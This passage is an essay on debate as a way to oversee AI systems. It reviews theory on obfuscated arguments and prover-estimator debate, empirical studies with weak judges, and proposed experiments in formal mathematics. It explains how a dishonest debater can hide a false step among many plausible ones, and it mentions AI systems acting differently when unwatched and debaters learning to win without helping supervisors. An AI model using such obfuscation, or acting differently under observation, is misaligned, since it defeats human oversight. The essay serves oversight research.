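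The judge has done ten small sums and read one receipt, but a competent opponent would have exposed a false total. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments can settle any question in PSPACE, the same large class that interactive proofs can settle. Debate relies on the opponent to expose false claims, while interactive proofs rely on the verifier's random questions.

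They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. An image classifier acted as the judge and saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two systems argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels.

Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because refuting a lie should be easier than telling one successfully. This is true of the receipts, because Bob can add up each half and find the false total. Debate gives much less protection when Bob knows a claim is false but can't tell which part is wrong.

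### An argument whose flaw neither side can find

Beth Barnes and Christiano ran into this difficulty while studying debates between people, and described it in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can build an argument out of so many plausible steps that the opponent cannot find the wrong one. The dishonest debater need not know which step is wrong either.

Prime numbers provide an example. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. The calculation proves this without giving the factors, 7 and 13. For a number with 600 digits, a computer can find the remainder in a moment, but it may have no practical way to find the factors.

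Let M be a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that M is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of M into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of M. The judge can see that M must be prime if all 1,000 claims are true. In fact 999 are true and one is false, because one of the ranges contains the smaller prime.

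Bob has calculated the remainder and knows Alice is wrong, but he has to pick a range to challenge, and his chance of picking the right one is one in 1,000. If he picks it, Alice divides it into 1,000 smaller ranges, and he has to guess again. If he picks wrongly, everything Alice defends from then on is true, and she wins.

In this case Bob could skip the ranges and show the judge his remainder. An honest debater in another field may have no such shortcut. For example, an engineer may be confident, from experience with many similar projects, that a plant design is dangerous. The designer presents 1,000 claims, each saying that one possible cause of an accident is under control. The engineer can tell the judge that one of the claims is probably wrong, but not which one.

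The judge can't solve this by believing Bob whenever he says there is a mistake somewhere. If M really were prime, Alice could give the same argument honestly, and a dishonest Bob could make the same vague objection. Long correct arguments would then always lose. If the judge instead demands that Bob name the mistake, long flawed arguments will win. Barnes and Christiano could not find a general rule for telling the two situations apart.

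### Putting a probability on each step

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Bob, now called the estimator, no longer has to name the false step. He says how likely each step is to be true. A simplified round goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob gives a probability for each.
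3. Alice picks one probability and says that it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until the question is simple enough for the judge to answer.

Bob can assign a probability of 99.9 per cent to the claim about each of the 1,000 ranges. If the judge treats the claims as independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Alice's argument therefore fails to establish that M is prime, even though Bob never located the factor. To show that one of his figures was badly wrong, Alice would have to know which range contains the factor, and she doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win this kind of game with about as much computing power as the opponent.

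The most important condition is stability. Suppose M really is prime and Alice is honest. Bob can give the same 99.9 per cent for every range, and the judge again arrives at 37 per cent. Each figure should be 100 per cent, but an error of a tenth of a percentage point is too small for Alice to win much by challenging it. Her true claim fails because the conclusion depends on differences that the debate can't detect.

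A stable argument doesn't have this weakness. If Alice claims that at least 600 of 1,000 wells are clean, changing each well's probability of being clean from 99.9 to 100 per cent raises the expected number of clean wells from 999 to 1,000, which doesn't affect her conclusion. The theorem protects honest provers who can find an argument like this, but it doesn't guarantee that every true claim has one.

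Long proofs tend to be unstable because one false step can ruin the whole argument, so debate is least reassuring for the arguments that a kernel checks best. Safety arguments could be more stable if they rely on several safeguards, any one of which would prevent an accident. But the safeguards' failures must also be independent of each other, and the evidence about AI checkers suggests that people should test this rather than assume it.

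The method also needs a judge who answers the final small questions correctly. A supervisor can check what a receipt says, but she may have no reliable way to settle whether an AI system would behave differently if it knew nobody was watching, no matter how finely the debaters divide that question.

### Debates before weaker judges

The most encouraging experiment used reading comprehension. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate two possible answers to questions about a story. Only the debaters could read the story, but a program marked which of their quotations really came from it. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 48 per cent without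 help.

More persuasive debaters made these judges more accurate. Both sides became more persuasive, but the side with the true answer had better quotations. The marked quotations also gave judges independent evidence, which reduces the danger of relying too much on the debaters.

However, these judges lacked information rather than skill, since they could have answered most of the questions by reading the story. A mathematician judging an AI-written proof has the full text and may still be unable to follow it.

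In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, using only AI models as judges. Debate led to better verdicts than a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. It also beat leaving the judge to answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but the results were mixed when they had no such advantage. Debate clearly helped judges who lacked information, but there was much less evidence that it could make up for a lack of ability.

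In the 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, only the human judges corrected their mistakes after a debate. This is another reason for caution, because developers would like to train debaters against cheap AI judges, much as prover-verifier games train provers against small verifiers. If AI judges respond to debate differently from people, this training could teach debaters to win in ways that do not help a human supervisor.

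### Hiding the certificate

Experiments like these need questions that are too hard for the judge but have answers the experimenters know. Most fields have few such questions, because if the best experts can't settle a claim, nobody can say whether a judge got it right. Formal mathematics has a great many, so an experimenter can give judges an explanation of a statement, hide the certificate, ask for a verdict and compare it with the kernel's result.

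The false statements have to be plausible. One good example is the claim that every odd number from 3 upwards is either a prime or a prime plus twice a square. For instance, 9 is 7 + 2 × 1² and 35 is 17 + 2 × 3². A persuasive explanation might be that larger numbers offer more squares to try, so exceptions become less likely. That reasoning is sensible, but the claim fails at 5,777, which a kernel can confirm by checking only 54 squares. The claim is true if it is limited to numbers up to 5,775. An experimenter could give some judges the true version and others the false one, so that neither the subject nor the style would reveal which version a judge had.

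A useful experiment would compare at least two groups of judges with similar training. One would see only the statements, and the other would also see explanations, hear a debate or question the system. The experimenters should report each group's overall accuracy and how often it accepts false statements, and should ask the judges how confident they are. They could repeat the test with students, mathematicians from other fields and specialists to find out how far the system's ability can exceed the judges' before a method stops helping.

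This need not take very much time. Each group would have to judge about 350 false statements to show reliably whether explanations raise the acceptance of such statements from 30 to 40 per cent. If each group also judged as many true statements, the two groups would give about 1,400 verdicts, which would take about 230 hours at ten minutes each. Full research proofs would take far longer, since First Proof used about one and a half expert-days for each solution it refereed. Short lemmas from existing Lean projects would be a sensible place to start, as long as the judges had not seen them before and could not look them up.

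Experimenters could use the October papers to test how well mathematicians and AI checkers judge real research. OpenAI has promised more Lean code, so the judges could record their verdicts on the uncertified papers now, and experimenters could score those verdicts as certificates arrive. A certificate would settle only whether a theorem is true. To find out whether judges can recognise a bad argument for a true theorem, experimenters would also need written proofs with known errors, some inserted on purpose.

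Success in these tests would not show that a method works for medicine or AI safety. Mathematical statements are more precise than most, and people can usually break a disputed proof into steps that somebody can settle. An argument that an AI system is safe also depends on measurements, on guesses about how the system will behave in new situations, and on a disputed definition of safety. Failure would be more informative. If judges accept false lemmas more often after hearing a debate about them, a company should not rely on that kind of debate to decide whether its next system is safe to release.
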